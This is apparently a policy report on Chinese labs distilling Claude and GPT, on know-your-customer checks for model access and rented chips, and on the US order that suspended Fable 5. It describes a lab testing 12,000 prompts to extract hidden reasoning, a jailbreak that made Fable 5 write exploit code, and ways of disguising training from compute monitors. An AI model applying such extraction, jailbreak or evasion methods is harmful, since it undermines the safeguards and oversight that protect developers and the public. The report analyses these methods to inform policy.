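Bans and publicity did not stop the laboratories. In its February post, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Five months later, it counted about 80 times as many in two weeks. Moonshot also returned on a larger scale, and MiniMax set up its own relay business through a shell company, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with Claude and GPT. For Alibaba, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to June 5 and over 151 million from May to July. If it counted them the same way, more than 122 million came after June 5, at over three times the earlier daily rate. Anthropic may have found older traffic that it had missed, but there is no sign in the figures that Alibaba was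 giving up.

Smaller operators have also returned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries, including some at military institutes, access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the relays involved. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

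To show that bans exclude a laboratory, Anthropic would need evidence that the laboratory had stopped getting Claude's answers. A lack of suspicious traffic isn't enough, because the laboratory may have found a better way to hide or started buying conversations from a reseller. A ban may also come too late. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a laboratory that loses its accounts after 20 million exchanges may already have most of what it wanted.

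Anthropic has therefore also tried to make the answers less useful. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing the full text, and newer models are harder to trick into revealing the rest. One laboratory responded by testing more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

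The best evidence that a defence changed a laboratory's plans comes from Z.ai. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came closest to the frontier in cybersecurity, Z.ai tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests interfered so much that Z.ai gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

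## Would know-your-customer rules on model access work?

An account ban comes after the customer has used the model. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would make the seller establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do before serving it, and then monitor whether its conduct is consistent with that information. Banks developed the practice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending it to companies that rent out computing power for AI, but not to those that sell access to models.

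### What banks do, and who would do it for a model

A US bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. For a person, this includes checking proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID. For a company, the bank also traces shareholdings up to the beneficial owner.

The bank then rates the customer's risk. A local bakery gets little attention, while a new trading firm with owners in three countries may have to explain where its money comes from. Once the account is open, the bank compares the payments with the customer's stated business and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.

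Sellers of model access could follow the same steps, but the work would fall on different companies depending on how the customer buys.

| What a bank does | Equivalent for a model | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the customer | Check an ID or company registration | Whoever opens the account: developer, cloud company or aggregator |
| Finds the beneficial owner | Trace shareholders up to the ultimate parent | Whoever opens the account |
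| Grades the risk | Ask more of customers who want large volumes or dangerous capabilities | The developer, which knows what the model can do |
| Watches conduct | Compare requests with the stated purpose | Whoever can see the requests, such as Microsoft for GPT on Azure |
| Reports suspicion | Tell a government agency | Any of them |

Know-your-customer rules are harder to apply to aggregators, which may have one account with the developer and thousands of customers of their own. Unless an aggregator checks those customers or passes their details on, the developer knows only the aggregator.

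The large sellers already do parts of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes their practice as verifying accounts and tracing requests, "not full regulatory KYC". Sellers also need records to monitor what customers do, and they may not keep them for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers an option that keeps none. By the end of a 45-day campaign like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, a seller that keeps logs for 30 days would have lost those from the first two weeks, unless an investigator had saved them.

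### The checks developers already run

OpenAI introduced a process called Verified Organization in April 2025. An organisation could unlock advanced models by presenting a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a broader process. OpenAI checks a person's ID and may also ask a business for its legal name, address, registration number, official documents and intended use. It may compare these with official registers and carry out "compliance or risk screening". Each person can verify only one account or organisation. An applicant that fails keeps the access it already had, so the check restricts only certain models and features. Some models require separate approval even after an applicant passes.

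Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. The company estimates that the process takes under five minutes, TechRadar reported. Anthropic may ask when a user tries certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Because the checks are selective, a barred user may never face one. Qian wrote that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the identity check.

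Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes the customer's owner in its published list of requirements, and the cloud companies' forms have the same gap. OpenAI's risk screening may cover ownership, and Anthropic could start tracing the owner from the customer's registration number.

Developers can vet customers much more thoroughly when they offer a model to only a few. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes how this could work for models with strong hacking capabilities. The developer, or a third party acting for it, would verify an organisation's legal status, assess its security practices and run background checks on named staff. Approved users would sign in with hardware keys and, for the riskiest models, might have to work at secured terminals in controlled facilities.

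Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the general public because of such dangers. That protection may not last long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, wrote that only five months later, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees took the comparison from an American developer they did not name.

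### Proposals to require more

Most know-your-customer proposals for model access would require more of customers as the risk rises, but they measure risk differently. Google DeepMind suggests that developers vet people who want models with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) instead bases the requirements on how risky the requested content is. Users asking about moderately risky subjects would verify their identity through a commercial service, at a one-time cost of under $2 each. Those asking about highly risky subjects would need a professional certification. The identity check would give developers an audit trail and some deterrence, but it would not investigate who owns a corporate customer.

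*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes access requirements that depend on how capable a model is. Anyone could use a deliberately limited model anonymously. Users of a more capable model would have to register and identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier. The Chinese-owned hotel in Dublin could then answer booking enquiries with a limited model without anyone needing to check who owned it.

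A seller can also set the threshold by volume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently Nvidia's, that mentions KYC screening for "users with high output needs". The paper gives the framework 0% for evidence that its containment measures would be sufficient. A per-account threshold would also miss campaigns like Moonshot's, which spread the work thinly over thousands of accounts.

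The proposal closest to Anthropic's ownership rule comes from the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). It would require AI resellers and business customers to disclose their beneficial owners all the way down the chain. The paper draws on the spyware trade, where companies set up foreign subsidiaries to escape export controls, as the Israeli company QuaDream did to reach European customers. The proposal would also track the officers and owners of restricted companies so that they couldn't start again under a new name. It sets no ownership threshold of its own and doesn't exempt small customers, but it recommends expanding the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, which uses a 50% threshold.

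*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology explore minimum standards for access controls and monitoring. The standards would mainly help smaller developers, cloud platforms and aggregators that don't know how to defend themselves. The memo sets no threshold for identity checks and leaves the details to the institute.

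In Congress, the main bills on distillation would punish people who sell access to barred users. Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act on August 5, 2026. It would have the government identify and penalise foreign account sellers who knowingly help barred users. The bill exempts tools that disguise a user's location so that people can express themselves freely online. Developers would not have to check anyone's identity, and they would share information with the government voluntarily.

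The BLADE Act also has a gap in its coverage of ownership restrictions. It defines an account seller as someone who helps a customer get around "location restrictions" in a developer's terms. A broker who opens a Claude account for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore might fall outside that definition, because Anthropic bars the company for its ownership rather than its location.

The House bill on model theft takes a similar approach to account sellers. The Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 43 to 0, according to a later IAPS memo, so this approach has support from both parties. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) calls on Congress to set know-your-customer rules for customers who rent computing power, but not for those who use models. For models, it calls for the FBI to work with AI companies against networks of automated accounts.

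### How many honest customers would a check flag?

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts and its rules bar 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A check catches 90% of the barred accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It finds 4,500 barred accounts and flags 19,900 honest ones, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 19{,}900} \approx 18\%.$$

As with the search for distillers' accounts, most flags are wrong because honest accounts far outnumber barred ones, here by 199 to 1.

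The developer could ask flagged customers for more information before closing any accounts. If each of the 24,400 flags took an hour to review, the work would occupy about 14 people for a year, at 1,800 hours each. If the reviewers cleared 95% of the flagged honest customers and mistakenly cleared 10% of the flagged barred ones, the developer would close 4,050 barred accounts and 995 honest ones. About 80% of the closures would then be correct, but 950 barred accounts would still be open.

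It could also require the check only for a model that barred customers particularly want. Suppose 50,000 accounts apply for that model and 5% of them belong to barred customers.

| | Check every account | Check applicants for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Barred accounts among them | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Barred accounts flagged | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 19,900 | 950 |
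| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 70% |

The same check is right far more often because barred customers make up a larger share of those checked. It also bothers about 19,000 fewer honest customers. But the developer leaves the other 2,500 barred accounts unchecked, so it must be willing to let them use its weaker models. This is the best argument for tiers, and it assumes the developer can tell which capabilities barred customers should not have.

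### When the account holder isn't the user

Qian's main objection to KYC is that the person who passes the check may not be the person sending the requests. An account on a relay can belong to a real person with genuine documents while strangers in China use it, so the developer's records can be accurate without identifying the actual users.

This objection is weaker for a company like Ant, whose reported Claude accounts were linked to its Singapore entity. Auditors, banks and regulators scrutinise such a company, and a law could make it an offence for a buyer to give a seller false information about its ultimate parent. Compulsory ownership checks should therefore work better on established companies than on relay operators, whose business already depends on breaking the rules.

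But a seller that knows who its customer is can still choose to serve it. OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Financial Times reporting cited by the Atlantic Council. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council doesn't suggest that the subsidiaries hid their parents, so the sellers might learn nothing new from a know-your-customer rule. To keep these companies out, the government or the developer would also need a rule about which customers to refuse.

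One possible answer from supporters of KYC to the relay problem is to make resellers check their own customers. An aggregator with proper contracts could do this, which would help with the aggregators that US agencies say strip out information about users, but a relay advertising on Taobao would ignore the requirement. Anthropic already forbids unapproved resale, so a new rule would help against relays only if it brought penalties that Anthropic can't impose itself.

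Another answer is to give unverified accounts only a small allowance and let each person verify only one account, as OpenAI does. This makes usable accounts scarcer and more expensive, so bans become more effective even if some false accounts pass the check. In the earlier example, a relay bought an account for $30 and earned $10 a day from it. If identity checks raised the price to $130, the account would take 13 days to pay for itself instead of three, and a ban on the tenth day would leave the relay with a loss.

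A strict check could put small relays out of business, but a large laboratory could still afford the higher price. At $130 each, the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign would cost $3.25 million instead of $750,000. More demand for verified accounts could also worsen the trade in borrowed identities that Qian describes, putting more people at risk of having their documents misused.

Monitoring after sign-up is the most promising answer, because the developer can compare an account's activity with what it learned about the customer through KYC. An account that sends 280 requests a day looks normal for a software company but strange for someone who signed up for help with letters. But customers can try to stay below any limit. Google DeepMind notes that bank customers split transactions across days or accounts to stay under the $10,000 level at which US banks must file a report.

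If one verified person or company is behind several accounts, a developer can add up the requests across them, as a bank can add up payments across one customer's accounts. If each account has a different verified holder, the developer has to go back to linking accounts by payment method and timing. Verification would still stop a banned person from opening another account in the same name.

### What honest customers give up

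Anthropic says that its verification partner, Persona, holds users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic can look at them, for example when reviewing an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them for training, and that it shares them with outsiders only when the law requires. Persona also collects templates of users' facial geometry, which count as biometric data, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). A user whose facial data is stolen can't easily change their face the way they could change a password.

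Chatbot logs may also contain more intimate information than bank records, since people ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and politics. Verification attaches a legal name to those conversations, so a leak or a court order could reveal both the user's identity and their questions. Keeping logs only briefly reduces this danger but makes slow campaigns harder to investigate.

An ownership rule doesn't require most of this data. It applies to companies, and a seller can learn a good deal about a company from registers and shareholder documents without photographing its staff. A seller could require these documents from business customers and not check individual subscribers. That would miss the ByteDance engineers who reportedly used personal subscriptions, but a passport check might miss them too.

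Under the proposed GUARD Act, almost anyone using an AI chatbot in the United States would first have to prove their age, and ticking a box would not be enough, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*. If Congress passed it, KYC would be less of an added intrusion, since users would already be proving their age. But a service can confirm that someone is an adult without keeping their name, while KYC depends on linking the name to the account.

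Some honest people will fail verification because they lack the right document. Anthropic accepts original physical IDs from most countries, but not digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs. Others will fail because they make a mistake. A developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of a physical ID. OpenAI rejected it, then told the developer that verification wasn't available to the organisation. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details of a decision. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a 2% error rate in the earlier example would affect 19,900 customers.

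Identity checks can also exclude people by nationality even when the rule concerns location. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories it supports, so a Chinese passport presumably doesn't qualify even if its holder lives in Berlin. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so a German permit may be enough, but a recent arrival might not have one yet. *Access Controls* acknowledges that fair access across countries is a weakness of its proposal.

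*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists exclusion, fragmentation and capture among the consequences of restricting access to AI. Know-your-customer rules could favour the largest sellers. A company the size of Google can easily employ 14 reviewers, but a small aggregator may find it cheaper to drop every customer whose ownership looks complicated.

Customers who can't pass a check, or don't want one, can use open-weight models. The House committees found that American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Strict checks on every user of an American model would give some lawful customers another reason to switch.

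## Should sellers of remote computing power have to know their customers?

A company that no American developer will serve can still build its own frontier model if it gets enough chips. US law bars exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent computing power from the same chips over a network (remote compute). China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports a claim by White House adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

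### How much computing power a barred company needs

A barred company can rent chips to train a model from scratch, to train an existing model on answers collected from Claude or GPT, or to run an open-weight model for its customers. Training from scratch takes far more computing power than training on collected answers, so a rule that applies only above a computing threshold may catch the first and miss the second.

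The usual measure is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. Training a model takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model takes about $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, producing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

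Suppose a laboratory trains a model on the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to Alibaba. If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens and the model uses 50 billion parameters per token, the training takes about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which 500 Nvidia H100-class chips could finish in about a day. A run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to train a large model from scratch, is over 1,700 times as large.

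Adding reinforcement learning to training on the collected answers would raise the smaller figure, but the total would probably still be too small for a rule aimed at very large training runs to cover. Such a rule could cover the earlier run that produced the laboratory's own base model, but a laboratory that starts from someone else's open-weight model doesn't need that run.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

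In January 2009 the Commerce Department said that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rules covered chips that moved between countries or changed hands abroad. A customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Malaysia doesn't move a chip or take possession of one.

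The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could therefore comply with US law while serving a Chinese laboratory that could not have bought the same chips for its own building.

### The Egan and Heim scheme

To address this gap, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

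The duty would apply once a customer's total FLOP reached a threshold, initially set at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models had needed that much at the time. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can calculate each customer's running total from billing records. The government would review the threshold regularly because better training methods let a laboratory get the same results with less computing.

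Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would check its incorporation papers, directors and board, and identify its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, under which a beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would therefore have to identify someone with a 30% stake, although that stake alone would not trigger Anthropic's majority test or the US government's 50% rules. The customer would also have to explain how it planned to use the computing power and, where relevant, the provider would look into anyone subletting it.

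After that, the provider would watch for warning signs, such as:

- directors who work for research institutions in a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need
- usage that looks like training when the customer said it would only run a model

The provider would report customers who fit a high-risk profile to the government. It would also exchange information with other providers to catch customers who split their work among several providers. Egan and Heim asked for guidance on how antitrust law applies to such exchanges. AI developers also want this guidance before they share evidence of distillation.

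They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and suggested refusing large amounts of computing power only to companies on the Entity List. They argued that a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity. They also preferred renting chips to exporting them, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time. This advantage largely ends when training finishes, because the customer can then download the model's parameters and keep them.

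The scheme focuses on developing models and does not address the computing needed to run them. It would not cover a barred company that rented chips only to serve an open-weight model.

### What a provider can see without reading the data

Heim and other co-authors returned to the provider's role in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which separates the work into verifying identity, classifying workloads and accounting for compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the accounting formula:

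$$\text{compute} = \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

For example, a customer rents 9,600 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and it can measure or estimate utilisation without seeing the customer's code.

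Identifying what the chips are doing is harder. Training draws a lot of power for long periods and sends heavy traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software using such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But customers who want to hide training will try to make the signals misleading. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers customers who disguise it as ordinary use of a finished model. The extra calculations that training requires still consume energy, so some trace should remain.

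Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. The provider can still see the size of the bill, but it may be unable to confirm what the customer said it would use the computing power for.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that customer checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). This objection is strong against reading what customers compute, but weaker against adding up their chip-hours, which providers already do for billing. Collecting directors' and owners' home addresses and identity numbers does create new personal records, but for far fewer people than checking every chatbot user would.

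### What US law has required since 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had only told Commerce to propose identity checks, although *Hardware-Level Governance* says the order imposed them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The proposal still had some basis, because a 2021 order had also called for identity checks.

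Cloud companies still had no reporting duty in June 2026, when two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor said companies needed "legal clarity" to make such reports.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department tried to apply existing export rules more broadly. It issued guidance warning that an exporter might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud company that would train models for customers headquartered in China, if the exporter knew the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a commercial chatbot would not normally meet that test, even if an army later downloaded the model.

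The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, including rented computing power. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. It had not become law by November 2026, when ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on it.

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the Senate. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported in August that, after the release of Kimi K3, the department had begun mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. On November 19 it put a new rule into force, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant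 computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. Officials decide applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving such customers on a large scale after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or risk losing future exports. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

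"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. This is low enough to affect any serious attempt to train a frontier model from scratch, but a laboratory renting 750 H100s could still complete the distillation in the example above in less than a day.

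The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. A company like ByteDance could need thousands of chips to recommend videos, but it could also use the same chips to train a language model. A data centre therefore has to know what its customer is running to apply the exemption honestly, and Egan and Heim considered this the hardest part of know-your-customer work to verify.

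The licence requirement covers exports and later transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to reach a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud company to identify that customer. Under these rules, a data centre in Malaysia must now make closer checks than one in Virginia. Wiley says the old position on remote access has been narrowed but not abandoned.

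### Splitting a training run among four providers

Suppose the government adopted the Egan and Heim scheme with a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the laboratory rented all 9,600 chips for 90 days from a single provider, it would use three times that amount, and the provider would notice. If it instead rented 2,400 chips from each of four providers, each would supply about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 25% below the threshold.

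If the laboratory uses its real name everywhere, each provider has an accurate record of its customer but doesn't know about the other three contracts. The duty to share information would reveal the run, because the four totals add up to $3 \times 10^{25}$. If the laboratory rents through four differently named subsidiaries, sharing would reveal the run only if the providers had also traced the subsidiaries to their owner.

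Early warnings would also help. Egan and Heim proposed alerts at set fractions of the threshold, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*. With an alert at 50%, each provider would raise one after about 60 days. If all the alerts went to the government, it could add up the totals and stop the run a month before it finished. But a laboratory that used ten providers would stay below the alert level at each of them.

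Splitting a training run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods let groups of chips work separately for long stretches. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Providers might recognise the regular exchanges from the volume of data and the internet addresses, but a customer can lengthen the intervals or hide the pattern. INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than a frontier model, so it doesn't show that a laboratory could split a frontier run without losing efficiency.

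The November 2026 rule makes splitting harder in one respect, because it counts chips instead of total FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods* distinguishes the capacity available to a customer at one moment from the work done over a period. The 2,400 chips at each provider come to about 38 million TPP, over three times the limit, so all four providers would need a licence from the start. To stay under the limit, the laboratory would have to split its chips across 13 data centres.

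| How the laboratory avoids the threshold | Duty most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Rents from four providers under its own name | Sharing totals between providers |
| Rents through four subsidiaries | Tracing beneficial owners, then sharing totals |
| Uses 13 separate data centres, each under the TPP limit | Sharing, or adding the sites together as one "linked" data centre |
| Disguises training as ordinary use | Monitoring usage after sign-up |

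The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This clearly covers one company's connected buildings, but may not cover 13 competitors' data centres connected only by the customer's software. If it does, each operator would need to know about the other 12 to comply, and the rule's summary doesn't mention a way for them to find out.

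*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests ways to find such a laboratory that don't depend on providers sharing information: registering clusters that exceed a certain speed or amount of memory, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. A laboratory that rents 9,600 chips has to pay for them, so an accountant may find the run even if data centre operators don't.

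### Fewer customers, but some are out of reach

Checking large compute customers adds proportionally less cost than checking users of a model. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Spending $50,000 to investigate a customer of that size would add 0.1% to the cost. The same check would make no sense for a customer with a $20 subscription.

The number of false alarms would also be manageable. If a provider had 200 customers above the threshold and wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would have 20 cases to review by hand, compared with 19,900 in the earlier example of a developer with a million accounts. Reviewers could visit a customer's office, interview its managers and ask for audited financial statements.

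But a large customer gives the seller more reason to accept weak evidence. Nvidia asks bulk buyers for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their managers and owners aren't Chinese nationals, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* ("How Nvidia AI chips blocked by the US flowed into China") (정, 2026), a report on a Financial Times investigation. Chinese companies reportedly used overseas entities to pass these checks. One company in the reported network was Megaspeed, a Singapore business that grew out of a Chinese games company's foreign arm and rents computing power to Chinese customers. In the year from December 2024, its Malaysian affiliate imported goods declared at $4.6 billion from an Nvidia partner. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the group in 2025.

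Banks were slow to comply with their own reporting duties for a similar reason. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce those duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Know-your-customer rules for compute would probably need the same kind of enforcement, but fining a foreign data centre, such as one in Johor, is much harder than fining a US bank.

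The United States can still pressure foreign data centres because they want more American chips, and an operator that ignores the new rule may be unable to buy the next generation. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Commerce Department can also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

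This pressure is weaker on an operator that already has its chips and doesn't plan to buy more from American companies. It could keep renting them to Chinese customers for years and risk little unless its own government acted or the US government punished it in some other way. A data centre that uses only Chinese chips has even less reason to comply. By contrast, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a request from any country without a foreign data centre's help.

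## Can governments order or enforce a refusal?

Anthropic's ownership rule is voluntary, and competitors don't have to copy it. A government could require developers to refuse access, or punish companies that evade the refusal. The United States made one developer refuse customers for 18 days in June 2026. It has prepared penalties for distillation but has hardly used them.

### The order of June 12, 2026

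On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

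Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company disabled both models for all customers worldwide and kept its older models running.

Gizmodo reported that the letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach a "military-intelligence end user" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. A report by Amazon researchers triggered the letter. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and with it Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

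The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld from China a capability that a Chinese company already supplied. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

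Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and that other departments had not formally reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

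### Why a bar on foreigners became a bar on everyone

The order was far wider than a bar on companies from rival states, but narrower in one respect, because the export rules do not count a company incorporated in the United States as foreign, no matter who owns it.

| Customer | Barred by the June order? | Barred by Anthropic's ownership rule? |
|---|---|---|
| French-owned bank in Paris | Yes | No |
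| Canadian on a work visa at an American firm in Seattle | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, at the same firm | No | No |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company, with only American staff | Apparently not | Yes |

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Billing and internet addresses give a person's location at best, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident of the United States.

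Business customers were a bigger obstacle. A company's software may send requests for thousands of employees through one key, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee who used the model indirectly, through an internal tool, could count too. Suppose 3% of office workers in the United States are foreign persons and they are spread evenly among employers. The chance that a firm with 100 users has none is

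$$0.97^{100} \approx 5\%.$$

Anthropic would have had to cut off nearly all such firms or get each of them to sort its own staff that evening.

An order against Chinese-controlled companies would have been much easier to follow, since Anthropic already refused to serve them and had been looking for them for months. Anthropic would still have missed some, such as a Singapore subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. A company enforcing its own rule can tolerate such mistakes and correct them later, but one facing the threat of prosecution has good reason to drop every customer whose ownership it can't establish. A compulsory ownership rule with immediate effect could therefore also shut out many innocent firms. Advance notice and a legal defence for sellers that had made reasonable checks would reduce this risk.

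### How the controls ended

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, by approving particular customers. A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A list of approved organisations is easier to apply than a test of nationality, because the seller only has to check whether a customer is on it. Such a list suits a model with a few hundred customers better than one that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

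On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. His letter named three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

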